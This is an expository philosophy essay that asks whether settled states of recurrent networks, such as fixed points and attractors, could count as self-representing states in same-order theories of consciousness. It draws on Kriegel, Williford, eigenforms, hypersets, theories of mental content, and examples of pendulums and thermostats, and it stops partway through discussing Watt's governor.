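# Recurrent fixed points and attractor states as candidate self-representing states

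## Settling networks and the theory that conscious states represent themselves

A recurrent network is a set of simple units, biological or artificial, that feed their activity back to one another, so that their activity at one moment depends on their activity the moment before. Some recurrent networks settle, meaning that their activity changes less and less until each step reproduces the one before. Same-order theorists in the philosophy of mind hold that a mental state is conscious when it represents itself, with no second state needed to represent it. The settled network state and the self-representing mental state seem alike because each stands in some relation to itself, but whether they have more in common depends on what the two relations are.

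### How a network settles

The state of a network is the list of all its units' activity values at one moment. A network of three units might be in the state (0.2, −0.7, 0.9). The update map f gives the next state from the current state and any input. If the input is constant or absent, and nothing in f is random, the starting state x determines all later states f(x), f(f(x)), and so on. A fixed point is a state x with f(x) = x, so a network that is exactly at a fixed point stays there.

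One unit is enough to see this. Let its activity x lie between −1 and 1, and let each update double x and then apply the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into that range. The update map is then f(x) = tanh(2x), and it has three fixed points. One is 0, because tanh(0) = 0. The others are about 0.9575 and −0.9575, and anyone with a pocket calculator can find them by starting near zero and pressing the same keys again and again. Here is the run from 0.1, with the residual, which is the distance between a state and its successor:

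| Updates so far | State | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | 0.0974 |
| 1 | 0.1974 | 0.1781 |
| 2 | 0.3754 | 0.2602 |
| 3 | 0.6357 | 0.2185 |
| 4 | 0.8542 | 0.0823 |
| 5 | 0.9364 | 0.0174 |
| 6 | 0.9539 | 0.0030 |
| 7 | 0.9569 | 0.0005 |

The residual rises before it falls because the unit starts close to 0, which is itself a fixed point, and takes a few updates to move away. A state with a small residual is therefore nearly at rest, but it could be approaching a fixed point or moving away from one.

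For one unit, a fixed point is stable if the slope of f there is smaller than 1 in size and unstable if it is larger. At a fixed point x of this map, the slope is 2(1 − x²). At 0 the slope is 2, so each update roughly doubles a small deviation (0.001 becomes 0.002, then 0.004), and the fixed point is unstable. At 0.9575 the slope is about 0.17, so each update leaves only about a sixth of the remaining gap, as the last rows of the table show. This fixed point is stable, and so is its mirror image at −0.9575.

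In a network with many units, the Jacobian replaces the single slope. It is a matrix of how strongly each unit's next value responds to a small change in each unit's present value. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which small deviations grow or shrink at each update along particular directions, and the spectral radius is the size of the largest eigenvalue. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, state that a fixed point of a recurrent network is stable if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size. If some are smaller than 1 and some larger, the fixed point is a saddle, which draws the state in along some directions and pushes it out along others.

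An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which the system returns from nearby starting points. Its basin of attraction contains all the starting states from which the system ends up there. In the one-unit example the attractors are 0.9575 and −0.9575, the basin of the first is every positive number, the basin of the second is every negative number, and 0 sits on the border. (Hopfield networks, a classic model of memory, use attractors of this kind as stored memories.)

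Some attractors are limit cycles, closed sequences of states that the system repeats, rather than fixed points. If the sign of the map is changed, to f(x) = −tanh(2x), the unit that starts at 0.1 alternates between positive and negative values with growing amplitude until it cycles between 0.9575 and −0.9575. Each of these two states returns after two updates, but neither is a fixed point. A network's long-run behavior can therefore be regular even if the network never settles into a single state.

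Trained networks are messier. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues trained recurrent networks to sort short requests, like those people give a voice assistant, into seven kinds of intent. Each word moves the network's state a step, so a sentence traces a path that ends in an outer region of the state space aligned with the output weights for one intent. They found a limited number of attractors and saddles underlying these paths. The network's answer depends on where the state is when the sentence ends, so an attractor can affect the result even if the state has not finished settling.

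### From two states to one

Most kinds of mental state can be conscious or unconscious. David Armstrong's example is a driver who "comes to" after miles of daydreaming, unaware of the road just traveled. The driver must have been seeing the road, or the car would have crashed. People with blindsight, who have lost part of the primary visual cortex, seem blind in part of their visual field but can guess with remarkable accuracy what is there. A natural explanation of what these perceptions lack is that a conscious state is one whose subject is in some way aware of being in it. This idea is usually called the transitivity principle, the name Peter Carruthers and Rocco Gennaro use in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

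Higher-order theorists combine the principle with the claim that to be aware of something is to represent it. On their account, a perception M of a ripe tomato is conscious when the perceiver is also in a second state, M\*, that represents M. David Rosenthal takes M\* to be a thought, while Armstrong and William Lycan take it to be more like a perception, produced by an inner sense. M\* is itself normally unconscious. It also has to be the right kind of representation, because someone who learns from a therapist about a repressed anger represents the anger, yet the anger may remain unconscious.

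In *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, Kriegel (2007) locates the dispute between higher-order and same-order theorists in how M and M\* must be related. Higher-order theorists allow them to be independent, so that either could occur without the other. Same-order theorists require a constitutive relation between them, one that holds necessarily.

The best reason for the tie, I think most readers of this literature would agree, is what happens without it.

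If M and M\* are separate states, M\* can occur with no M for it to represent, much as someone can hallucinate an elephant. Rosenthal accepts this. He cites dental patients who report pain although the relevant nerves are dead, and he counts them as having a conscious experience as of pain. But then M\* is enough for the experience on its own, and being represented is no longer what makes a state conscious. Kenneth Williford, in *Representationalisms* (2015), thinks this problem alone should persuade anyone who likes the higher-order idea to adopt the same-order version, in which a state represents itself and so cannot lack a target.

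The move does not rule out every error, as Williford grants. The represented state exists, but its description of itself can still be false. In *An Acquaintance Alternative to Self-Representationalism*, Giustina gives a case that Kriegel's later theory allows, in which an experience represents banana but represents itself as representing strawberry, and it tastes of strawberry to the subject.

Kriegel has other arguments for the tie. One is that our awareness of our experiences seems direct, whereas on the two-state view M normally helps to cause M\*, which takes time, so a process stands between an experience and its owner's awareness of it. Another is a regress. Our awareness of our experiences seems to be part of what having them is like, so M\* ought to be conscious too. It would then need a further state to represent it, and so on without end, unless M\* is already part of what it represents.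 Levine, reviewing Kriegel's 2009 book on the theory, is not convinced by the regress. On the two-state view, to introspect is to form a third state about the second. People who introspect would then always find awareness of their experience, as they do, even if M\* were unconscious the rest of the time. That reply seems right, so the missing target is the stronger argument.

Same-order theorists disagree about how M and M\* are related, and Kriegel's paper classifies their views. In the strongest version, which he calls SOMT1, M and M\* are identical, and a state is conscious if and only if it suitably represents itself. Williford has defended this version, and so did Kriegel at one time. In the other main version, M\* is a part of M and represents either the whole of M (SOMT2) or another part of M (SOMT4). The parts are logical parts. For example, being glad that the weather is nice includes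 believing that it is nice, and the belief is not an additional act. Kriegel counts Robert Van Gulick and Gennaro as allies of this part-whole version.

Kriegel came to favor the view that one part of a conscious state represents another, largely because nothing causes itself and the usual naturalistic accounts of representation require a causal link. This view may be the two-state theory under another name. Kriegel responds by distinguishing a complex from a sum. A molecule is a complex because it ceases to exist when its bonds break, even if every atom survives. Similarly, Kriegel argues, M\* and the part it represents form one conscious state only if a real psychological process integrates them. He thinks Van Gulick's account includes this requirement and Gennaro's does not, though Gennaro rejects that reading. Levine doubts that the requirement helps, because nobody has explained how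 the two contents would merge.

All of them have an ancestor in Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Brentano wrote that when someone hears a sound, the sound is the primary object of the hearing and the hearing itself is its secondary object. Seron (2012), in *Conscious, Mental, Intentional*, stresses that this is a single act with two objects. The hearing apprehends itself only incidentally, in apprehending the sound. Kriegel lists Brentano under the identity version. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano (1838-1917)*, he held that an experience includes a perception of itself as a necessary part. That sounds more like the other version, but Brentano thought this part could not be detached the way a grain can be taken from a heap.

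### Information, representation and content

Same-order theory is about representation, which is easily confused with the much weaker notion of information. In Claude Shannon's sense, one variable carries information about another when knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) gives the standard examples, in which no mind is involved: smoke carries information about fire, and tree rings carry information about a tree's age.

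The one-unit network also carries information about its starting state. If the unit is equally likely to start at a positive or a negative value, the sign of its settled state reveals the sign of the start, which is exactly one bit of information. This even meets the stricter definition proposed by the philosopher Fred Dretske. As *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* reports it, R carries information about S if the probability of S given R is 1, while the probability of S given the background conditions alone is less than 1. Here the two probabilities are 1 and one half. Still, few people would say that the settled value 0.9575 is about where the unit started.

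A representation is about something, and it can be right or wrong about it. Dretske's definition doesn't allow for error, since R cannot carry the information unless S is the case. Shannon's looser notion has a related gap, which *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. The wearer at first reaches left for things that are on the right. The natural explanation is that the wearer's visual system misrepresents where things are, but Shannon information doesn't capture this difference from normal vision, because the wearer's visual states depend on the scene as reliably as anyone else's.

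Most attempts to say what is missing appeal to how a state is used. A consumer is a process that uses a state to guide what the system does next, and on these accounts a state represents something partly because of what its consumers do with it. Blind people who wear a device that turns a camera image into touches on the back at first feel only tickling. Once they have controlled the camera themselves for a while, they begin to perceive objects at a distance. The touches are the same as before, but the systems that plan and control action now use them differently. On one reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Van Gulick explains self-representation similarly, holding that a perception comes to be about itself as well as the world when it is available to the subject's self-model.

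Researchers can also test whether a system uses the information in its state. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes between information that researchers can decode from a network's state and information that later computation uses. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. The usual test is to remove or alter the information and see whether later processing changes as expected.

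How much of this a state needs to count as a representation depends partly on the purpose. Baker and colleagues point out that in machine learning any hidden layer "represents" its input, and that this loose usage is useful there. Wu sets a stricter standard, under which the state must stand for something, the system must use it in a way that is sensitive to what it stands for, and a mismatch must count as an error by the system's own organization, regardless of what an observer thinks. The self-representation that matters to same-order theorists is representation in this stricter sense, where the things represented include the state itself or a part of it.

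Kriegel's later theory adds further conditions on self-representation, which Giustina illustrates with example sentences. "All the sentences of this paper are written in English" refers to itself only as one of many sentences. "This sentence is written in English" refers to itself in particular. It also refers to itself as itself, which a description that merely happened to fit it would not do. This is still not enough for consciousness, because the sentence has meaning only through readers who interpret it, and a conscious state must have its content without being interpreted.

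The same sentences show why we should distinguish a state from its content. "Snow is cold" is also written in English, but that isn't part of its meaning. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, distinguishes the vehicle, the physical state that has causes and effects, from the content, which is what the vehicle means. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, warns against assuming that the properties of one belong to the other. In the one-unit network, the vehicle is an activity of 0.9575. Being a fixed point is a property of that vehicle, which anyone can confirm by computing the residual. It is a question of content what the activity is about, if anything.

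Kriegel says that the main problem for the identity version is explaining how a state could represent itself, and that it isn't enough to insist that conscious states just do. A recurrent network at a fixed point at least provides a physical relation between a state and itself, since the update map takes in the state and returns the same state, with no second state involved. Combined with same-order theory, this suggests that a state represents itself if the network maps it to itself.

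## Whether a state that maps to itself is thereby about itself

Heinz von Foerster came close to this suggestion in 1976. He was a founder of second-order cybernetics, which studies observers as part of the systems they observe. He asked what stays the same when an agent keeps observing its surroundings and acting on them for a long time. Fields, Hoffman and colleagues define his two terms in *Eigenforms, Interfaces and Holographic Encoding*. An eigenform is an observation that stays the same under some class of actions, in the limit of long interaction, and an eigenbehavior is an action that leaves some eigenform the same. Von Foerster proposed that the familiar objects of experience are eigenforms. A cup would be whatever stays constant while someone looks at it, turns it around and picks it up.

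In *Eigenforms and Quantum Physics*, Kauffman (2011) represents an object that observation leaves unchanged as O(A) = A, where A is the object and O is the observer, treated as an operation. In his example, an operation F draws a box around whatever it receives. Applying F repeatedly to an empty box produces a nest of boxes. If the nest is infinitely deep, adding another box around the outside doesn't change it, so the nest X satisfies X = F(X). Kauffman admits that nobody can draw such a nest, so people imagine it instead.

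The equation O(A) = A means only that observing leaves the form of A unchanged, and Kauffman calls it "a most schematic description" of how an observer relates to an object. He goes beyond the equation when he takes from the philosopher Charles Peirce the idea that human beings are "signs for ourselves" and calls eigenforms the mathematical companions of Peirce's work. If that is right, a fixed point is a sign that stands for itself, but the algebra alone does not show this.

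Fixed points are also common in the domain considered in *Reflexivity and Eigenform* (Kauffman, 2009), where every transformation has one. The members of this domain act on one another, and ab is the result of a acting on b. Describing a new operation in terms of existing members adds that operation to the domain. For any transformation F, let G be the member that acts on x by letting x act on itself and then applying F, so that Gx = F(xx). Replacing x with G gives GG = F(GG), so F leaves GG unchanged. The domain is special, since f(x) = x + 1 has no fixed point on the ordinary number line. Still, it would be odd if every transformation in the domain produced something with a meaning just by having a fixed point.

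Fields and colleagues hold that an eigenform encodes the consequences of an agent's actions for the agent's evolutionary fitness. They add that an object's persistence in time encodes how robust its eigenform is as an attractor. So on their account an eigenform carries information about itself, or at least about its own stability. But it carries this information for an agent that evolution has equipped to use it in choosing actions, and much of the information concerns other things, since dealing with one object can change what happens with the next.

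Kim's (2025) conference poster, *A Recursive Stability Model of Qualia*, models qualia, the felt qualities of experience, as fixed-point states of neural circuits that refer to their own outputs. Kim holds that this captures the immediacy of experience and the way an experience's existence seems to be the same thing as its subject's awareness of it. The candidates include the CA3 region of the hippocampus, sustained activity in the prefrontal cortex and the attention mechanism of large language models, but Kim leaves testing them to future research. A circuit with feedback receives its own output, and one may say it refers to that output in the sense that one spreadsheet cell refers to another, but a spreadsheet cell isn't right or wrong about the cell it takes its number from.

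### Sets that contain themselves

Other theorists have used sets rather than operations. In standard set theory, the axiom of Foundation rules out any set that is a member of itself. Alternative theories allow such sets, which are informally called hypersets. The simplest hyperset, A = {A}, has itself as its only member. In one popular version of the theory, every suitable diagram of points and arrows depicts exactly one set, and a single point with an arrow looping back to it depicts A.

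A set that contains itself might appeal to a same-order theorist as a model of a self-representing state. If membership stands for representation, a perception of a tomato that also represents itself is a set with two members, the tomato and the set itself, and no endless series of further states has to follow. Williford published a hyperset model in 2006 and describes it in *Representationalisms, Subjective Character, and Self-Acquaintance* as the skeleton of a theory on which thoughts about oneself work like the phrase "this very state", which picks out whichever state it occurs in.

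"Skeleton" seems the right word for the model. It shows that a state can have itself among its objects without contradiction, which many people doubt. But membership stands for representation because the modeler chose that interpretation, and the mathematics would be the same under another. Williford himself now thinks that self-representation is the wrong notion to use. He prefers self-acquaintance, a direct awareness that each episode of consciousness has of itself and that does not consist in representing anything.

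Goertzel (2011), in *Hyperset Models of Self, Will and Reflective Consciousness*, starts from the old slogan that consciousness is consciousness of consciousness. Hypersets allow him to write f = f(f), a function that takes itself as input and returns itself, but he notes that this equation reveals little about consciousness. In his more elaborate working definition, being reflectively conscious of a tree means having in one's mind the declarative knowledge that one's reflective consciousness of the tree correlates with the tree's being a pattern in one's overall state of mind. This definition contains the term it defines, which hypersets permit. But the state it describes is about something only because it includes declarative knowledge, a notion Goertzel takes as given.

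Goertzel treats hypersets as patterns that an observer can find in a brain or a computer, and does not claim that either one is a hyperset. A finite system may contain the first several terms of a sequence C, G(C), G(G(C)), .... An observer can describe these terms compactly as steps toward the hyperset X = G(X), and if the observer judges the hyperset simpler than the full list, it counts as a pattern in the system. Whether the self-containing structure is present therefore depends partly on the observer's standard of simplicity. Goertzel presents the models as hypotheses that he has not yet validated.

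### Input, output and content

A network can settle into a state that maps to itself without infinite nesting or unusual axioms. In x = f(x), the state x is both the input and the output of the update map, but neither role seems to make it about anything. The squaring function maps 1 to itself and 3 to 9, but nobody concludes from this that 1 is about itself or that 9 is about 3.

The view that a state is about itself because it maps to itself faces a problem. The function tanh(2x) maps 0.1 to 0.1974. Is 0.1974 therefore about 0.1? If it is, then every state of every deterministic system is about the state before it, and a fixed point is just the case in which the two have the same value. Even the states of a rock would then be representations, which seems implausible. If 0.1974 is not about 0.1, then the map does not in general make its outputs about its inputs, and it is hard to see why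 it would do so when the two happen to be equal.

The same activity can also be a fixed point in one network and not in another. For example, 0.9575 maps to itself under tanh(2x) but to −0.9575 under −tanh(2x). Whether a state is a fixed point therefore depends on the map as well as the state, so a process that could read only the activity value could not tell that the state was a fixed point. This does not refute the proposal, because many philosophers think that what a state is about depends on its surroundings.

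### What a settled state carries information about

Mutual information is the standard measure of how much Shannon information one variable carries about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X, or the uncertainty about it, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Knowing X leaves no uncertainty about X, so H(X|X) = 0 and I(X;X) = H(X). Every variable therefore carries all the information there is about itself. For a fair coin flip, this is one bit, which reflects only that there are two equally likely outcomes.

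Settling reduces a state's information about itself. Suppose the one-unit network starts at one of 2,000 equally likely values, half of them positive and half negative. Its entropy, which equals its information about itself, is the base-2 logarithm of 2,000, or about 11 bits. After ten updates, a unit that started at 0.1 and a unit that started at 0.9 are both at 0.9575 to four decimal places. In exact arithmetic they would never meet, because tanh(2x) gives different outputs for different inputs, but any limit on precision merges them. Once the network has settled from every starting value, only one bit of entropy remains, the sign of the starting value. If self-information measured self-representation, the unit would therefore have represented itself far better before it settled.

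The present value of a settled unit predicts its next value perfectly, as does the present state of any deterministic network, settled or not. Before the unit settles, someone predicting its next value needs to know the update map. Afterward, they can repeat the current value without knowing the map. The amount of information about the next state is then also one bit, because only one bit of uncertainty remains.

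### Whether a state can cause itself

Causal theories of content try to supply what information alone lacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, they share the idea that a mental symbol means dog because dogs cause it. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 work helped start the current interest in such theories, asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy when Judy has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph resembles both twins, but it is apparently a picture of Judy because she played the right part in producing it.

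If a state can only be about its cause, self-representation looks impossible. Todd Buras argued in 2009 that some thoughts are about themselves, such as the thought "This thought is realized in brain tissue". Because he also held that nothing causes itself, he concluded that some thoughts are not about their causes. Mikkel Gerken presents the conflict as a puzzle in which three claims that many philosophers accept appear incompatible: that some thoughts intrinsically represent themselves, that mental representation has to meet a certain causal condition, and that nothing causes itself.

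The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers causal theorists a reply. Stampe, Dretske and Jerry Fodor all stated their theories as sufficient conditions for meaning, so they can allow that some thoughts get their content in another way. A thought may be like a sentence, whose parts get their meaning from their causes and whose overall meaning depends on how those parts are combined. The thought about brain tissue could then refer to itself without causing itself. This is a fair defense of causal theories, but it doesn't explain how the settled unit could be about itself. An activity of 0.9575 has no parts that work like words, and the proposal was that the state would get its content by returning to itself.

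There is a better reply. A self-sustaining state lasts for a while, and the unit is at 0.9575 now because it was at 0.9575 one update ago. An earlier moment of the state therefore causes a later moment of exactly the same type, and no event has to cause itself. The loop is in the wiring and not in time. (Philosophers do discuss loops in time, in which an event causes others that in turn cause it. Newman (2025), in *Causal Loops and Direct Self-Causation*, reports that almost everyone rejects self-causation as incoherent, and that a popular response to such loops allows it only by way of intermediate events. A recurrent network doesn't need even that much.)

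The later moment, though, may merely copy the earlier one rather than represent it. Copies normally keep the content of the original without becoming about the original. A photocopy of a map of Paris exists largely because of the original map, but it is still a map of Paris, not of the original map.

Causal theorists also have a reason to deny that a settled state is about itself just because it maps to itself. When someone sees a dog, a chain of causes runs from the dog, through the pattern of light on the retina, to a symbol in the brain. Causal theorists have to explain why the symbol means the dog and not the retinal pattern, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do so. Any explanation will have to discount causes that come late in the chain, and a settled state's most immediate cause is the same state a moment earlier. A theory that counted this cause as what the state is about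 would risk implying that all perception is about retinas and nerves.

Even if the later moment did represent the earlier one, a state would be representing its predecessor, which the two-state theory already allows. If the two moments belong to one lasting state, as a defender might say, then one stretch of that state causes another, and the state as a whole still doesn't cause itself.

The version of same-order theory that Kriegel later favored, in which one part of a conscious state represents another part, fits a network better. Kriegel answers the objection that parts of one thing cannot cause each other with the example of a hard-boiled egg, which is hard because someone boiled it, even though its hardness and its boiledness are both aspects of the same egg. In a network, the parts can be different units. Suppose that the activity of group B depends on the activity of group A one update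 earlier. While the network is changing, B reflects A's previous activity, which may differ from its present activity. Settling removes this mismatch because A's activity then stays the same from one update to the next.

This is not enough to make the whole state represent itself. Kriegel suggests that a part can represent the whole by representing another part, as a painting can show a cabinet by showing its front door. He adds that this may work only where the whole depends on how its parts connect, as a cabinet does. *Indirect representation and the self-representational theory of consciousness* traces this step to cases that Kriegel finds intuitive, such as seeing an apple by seeing its front surface. In those cases, the painting or perception already represents something. For groups A and B, we have so far established only that the activity of one varies with the activity of the other.

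### Whether a settled state can be wrong about itself

Suppose the state 0.9575 represents itself as being 0.9575. That representation cannot be false. The same is true of any other state that represents itself this way, including 0.3754, which the unit passes through while settling, since that state is exactly 0.3754. If a disturbance pushes the settled unit down to 0.9, the unit is simply at 0.9 and has not misrepresented 0.9575. The next update takes it to 0.9468.

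Some philosophers welcome the idea that self-representation is infallible. In *Phenomenal consciousness with infallible self-representation*, Kidd (2009) responds to an objection by Josh Weisberg. In Giustina's example, an experience of banana represents itself as an experience of strawberry and so tastes of strawberry. The self-directed part then determines what the experience is like independently of the part it represents, and the relation between the two parts explains nothing.

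Kidd denies that a conscious state can misrepresent itself. On this account, self-representation refers directly, as words like "I" and "this" do. A person with amnesia who says "I" still refers to the right person. Similarly, a self-representation within a conscious state gets its object from the state in which it occurs. The guarantee depends on the self-representation occurring within a conscious state, so Kidd calls the infallibility contingent and accepts that self-misrepresentation is logically possible.

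Kidd's self-representations differ from settled states because they have a rule for what they refer to. Kidd starts with something that already has content, gives the rule, and then explains why the representation can't misrepresent itself where it occurs. The word "I" can be a useful comparison because it also has such a rule. A settled activity of 0.9575 never misrepresents itself either, but we don't yet have a rule for what it refers to.

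A state could be wrong if we read it as a prediction that the next state will be the same. On this reading, 0.1 is false, because 0.1974 follows it, and 0.9575 is true. The residual measures the size of the error. This is probably the most charitable way to give x = f(x) a content, since it distinguishes fixed points from other states and allows for mistakes.

Still, the prediction would be about the next state, not the present one. Nothing in the unit treats its activity as a prediction, either. The update map tanh(2x) replaces the old value with the new one without comparing them and correcting whichever is at fault. The case for calling the state a prediction would be stronger if the network had a further process that compared the two values and changed the network's behavior when they differed.

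### Function and resemblance

Teleological accounts of content derive what a state is about from its biological or learned function, and they focus mainly on the processes that use the state. Roughly, a state represents whatever must be true for those processes to succeed in the way that evolution or learning shaped them to. For example, beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, and other beavers take cover. Taking cover helps them only if there is danger, so a splash made when there is none is false.

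Ruth Millikan, who gave this example, holds that the splash can also represent the time at which it occurs. Williford uses her point to argue against same-order theory. If a tail splash can be partly about itself, then being about itself does not make something conscious. The example also counts against the idea that self-representation needs a settled state, because a splash is over in a moment and its content depends on how other beavers respond.

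The update map is a poor candidate for the consumer of the settled state. It uses the state to determine what the system does next, but at a fixed point it only produces the same state again, and it does so equally well whatever else is the case. The beavers' response to a splash, by contrast, succeeds only if there is danger nearby, so the splash can signal danger correctly or incorrectly. If a network's function were to hold a value steady, failing to hold it would be a malfunction, but it would be a misrepresentation only given a further account of how the rest of the system relied on the value.

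Teleological accounts make content depend on history, which gives a further reason to distinguish having content from being a fixed point. Suppose that an accident gives one network the same connections that training has given another. Both networks have the same update map and therefore the same fixed points, but only the trained network's states have functions, so only those states have contents. Williford uses a similar case to reject teleological accounts of consciousness. He considers Swampman, a creature formed by chance with the same arrangement of atoms as an ordinary person, and finds it absurd that a missing history should make Swampman unconscious. The objection has force if consciousness is a form of representation, but rejecting one account of content is not by itself a reason to think that repetition gives a state content.

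A related view concerns representations of the self as a lasting subject rather than of a single mental state. *Selfhood as Self-Representation* distinguishes these from other representations by their roles in the mind rather than their contents. They help to integrate a person's inner states at one time, they connect past, present and future, and they distinguish one self from another. A stable state could help with some of this, perhaps by holding a plan steady while other processes consulted it, but it would then presumably represent the plan rather than the self.

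Structural accounts derive content from resemblance. On these accounts, a map represents a city because distances on the map correspond to distances in the city. This makes self-representation too easy, since every state resembles itself perfectly, whether or not it is a fixed point. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, resemblance is also symmetric, while representation usually isn't; for example, a sitter resembles their portrait but doesn't represent it.

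Resemblance also cannot determine which of two perfect matches a state represents, as the case of Judy and Trudy showed. Two copies of the same network, both settled at 0.9575, resemble each other as closely as each resembles itself. Williford makes a similar point about self-models. Someone who acted through an exact model of their own body might unknowingly be controlling a double. The model would fit and the control would work, but the person could not tell from either that the model was of themselves. A structural account could require that the system use the resemblance in a particular way, but then much of the explanation would again depend on the consumer.

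### The choice of time step

Whether a state is a fixed point also depends on how many updates count as one step. The sign-reversed unit, with f(x) = −tanh(2x), alternates between two values that are not fixed points of f but are fixed points of f applied twice. In general, every state on a cycle of k steps is a fixed point of f applied k times.

Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), two updates of −tanh(2x) have exactly the same effect as two updates of tanh(2x). An engineer who records the unit only at every second update therefore could not tell whether it had settled, as it does under tanh(2x), or was flipping between positive and negative, as it does under −tanh(2x). If the settled state is about itself and the flipping states are not, the difference must lie in the updates that the engineer missed.

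Kauffman gives a more extreme example, R(x) = −1/x, which turns 1 into −1 and −1 back into 1. No real number is a fixed point of R, because x = −1/x would require x² = −1. However, applying R twice returns every number except 0 (where R is undefined) to itself, so two steps of R amount to the identity map, and every state is a fixed point. Kauffman finds a fixed point for R itself by admitting imaginary numbers, since i = −1/i. Whether there is a fixed point therefore depends on which numbers count as states, as well as on whether a step is one application of R or two.

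A defender can reply that some steps are more natural than others. If a network has a clock and one update rule, f is the real step, and f applied twice is only a way of describing it. In a system that changes continuously, an equilibrium stays the same over every interval, while a cycle returns to the same state only after whole periods. Requiring a state to stay the same over every interval seems reasonable, and it rules out cycles.

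The definition of a fixed point is harder to apply to systems that don't have one obvious step. In a language model, for instance, an update could be a single layer or a whole pass through all the layers. What counts as the same state can also vary. Kauffman requires only that an object keep its form for the observer, and he allows it to move and change shape in the meantime. The average activity of a group of neurons can likewise stay constant while the individual neurons take turns firing, so the group is at a fixed point if we describe it by its average activity, but not if we describe it neuron by neuron.

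The requirement also doesn't exclude the identity map, which maps every state to itself. A number in a memory chip stays the same while no program changes it, as does a word carved in stone. If mapping to itself were enough to make a state about itself, the number would be about itself for as long as it stayed unchanged.

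## Pendulums, thermostats and other physical equilibria

The unchanging number in a memory chip is one case of a wider problem, the liberality objection, which is that the proposal makes far too many things represent themselves. The argument has four steps:

1. A state represents itself if its system's dynamics map it to itself.
2. The dynamics of a physical system at equilibrium map its state to itself.
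3. So every physical system at equilibrium is in a state that represents itself.
4. If representing itself is what makes a state conscious, all these states are conscious.

Most people would find the last step absurd, since it applies to a teacup on a table. Stopping at the third step isn't much better, because if resting teacups represent themselves, self-representation no longer tells us how experiences differ from teacups. In *When does a control system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) dismiss the idea that every physical system computes on similar grounds, arguing that it is either false or trivially true and so uninformative.

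### A pendulum and a heated room

The state of a pendulum consists of two numbers, its angle θ from the vertical and the rate θ′ at which the angle is changing. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, gives an equation for a pendulum that hangs from a turning spindle. Without the turning, it becomes

θ″ = −(g/l) sin θ − rθ′

where θ″ is the angular acceleration, g is gravity, l is the pendulum's length and r is the strength of the damping. For an update map, let f give the state one second later. The pendulum stays where it is only if θ′ and sin θ are both zero, so there are two fixed points: hanging straight down and standing straight up. (A swinging pendulum also passes through the lowest point, but it is moving at the time, so its state there is not a fixed point.)

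Suppose the pendulum is a weight on a rigid rod one meter long, and r is 0.5 per second. Near the bottom, the swing shrinks by about 22% each second, so a 10-degree swing falls to less than a hundredth of a degree in half a minute. Hanging at rest is therefore an attractor. The upright position is a saddle, and a pendulum released a thousandth of a degree away from it leans about 3 degrees after three seconds and falls soon afterward. Both the hanging pendulum and the perfectly balanced one satisfy x = f(x).

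A heated room can also settle at a steady temperature. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 °C. In every ten-minute step, the heater adds 0.4 degrees for each degree the room is below 20, and the room loses a tenth of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. If it is 0 °C outside, each step takes the room from temperature T to 0.5T + 8. A room that starts at 10 °C goes to 13, 14.5 and 15.25, and settles at 16, where the heat gained equals the heat lost. If it is 10 °C outside, the room settles at 18. It never settles at 20 in cold weather, because the heater would be off at 20 and the room would cool.

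Many thermostats only switch the heat on and off. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) considered one that turns the heat on a degree below the setting and off a degree above it. The temperature of a room with this thermostat usually drifts up and down between those two points, so the system has a limit cycle rather than a fixed point.

Both kinds of thermostat need a sensor, such as a metal strip that bends as it warms. If the bend is about anything, it is about the temperature of the room. If someone holds a candle under the strip in a cold room and the heat goes off, it is natural to say that the thermostat has misrepresented the room. The strip really is bent that far, so the thermostat has not misrepresented the strip.

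### What thermostats and governors represent

McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to the on-off thermostat, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He meant this partly as a provocation and admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, but he thought doing so was legitimate and sometimes practical. For example, if someone has cut the wires to the furnace, saying that the thermostat still knows the room is too cold may help with the repair. McCarthy did not ascribe any introspective beliefs to the thermostat, such as the belief that it believes the room is too hot.

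The heating in McCarthy's house shows what a device would need in order to represent something about itself. The upstairs was too hot because a valve had stuck and the controller could not shut off the hot water. Nothing in the system registered the failure. McCarthy imagined a better system that would know whether its actions had succeeded and adapt when they had not, which would take extra equipment. A house with a stuck valve can still settle at a steady temperature, so the steady temperature does not reveal the fault.

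The philosopher Daniel Dennett was also willing to ascribe beliefs to thermostats, though he thought that even "the room is too cold" attributed too much to them, because the same mechanism, with a different sensor and output, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. On his account, richer connections to the world make a state more definitely about one thing. He also discussed a lectern, whose behavior anyone can predict by supposing that it wants to stay where it is. This supposition adds nothing, since everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put. A pendulum at rest seems no better a candidate for beliefs than the lectern.

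James Watt's steam governor has caused a longer dispute. Watt needed to keep an engine's speed steady while its load varied, for example when a mill connected another loom. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two hinged arms that carry heavy balls. When the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows too much, the arms drop and open the valve. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the governor controls the engine without representing anything, and that minds may work similarly.

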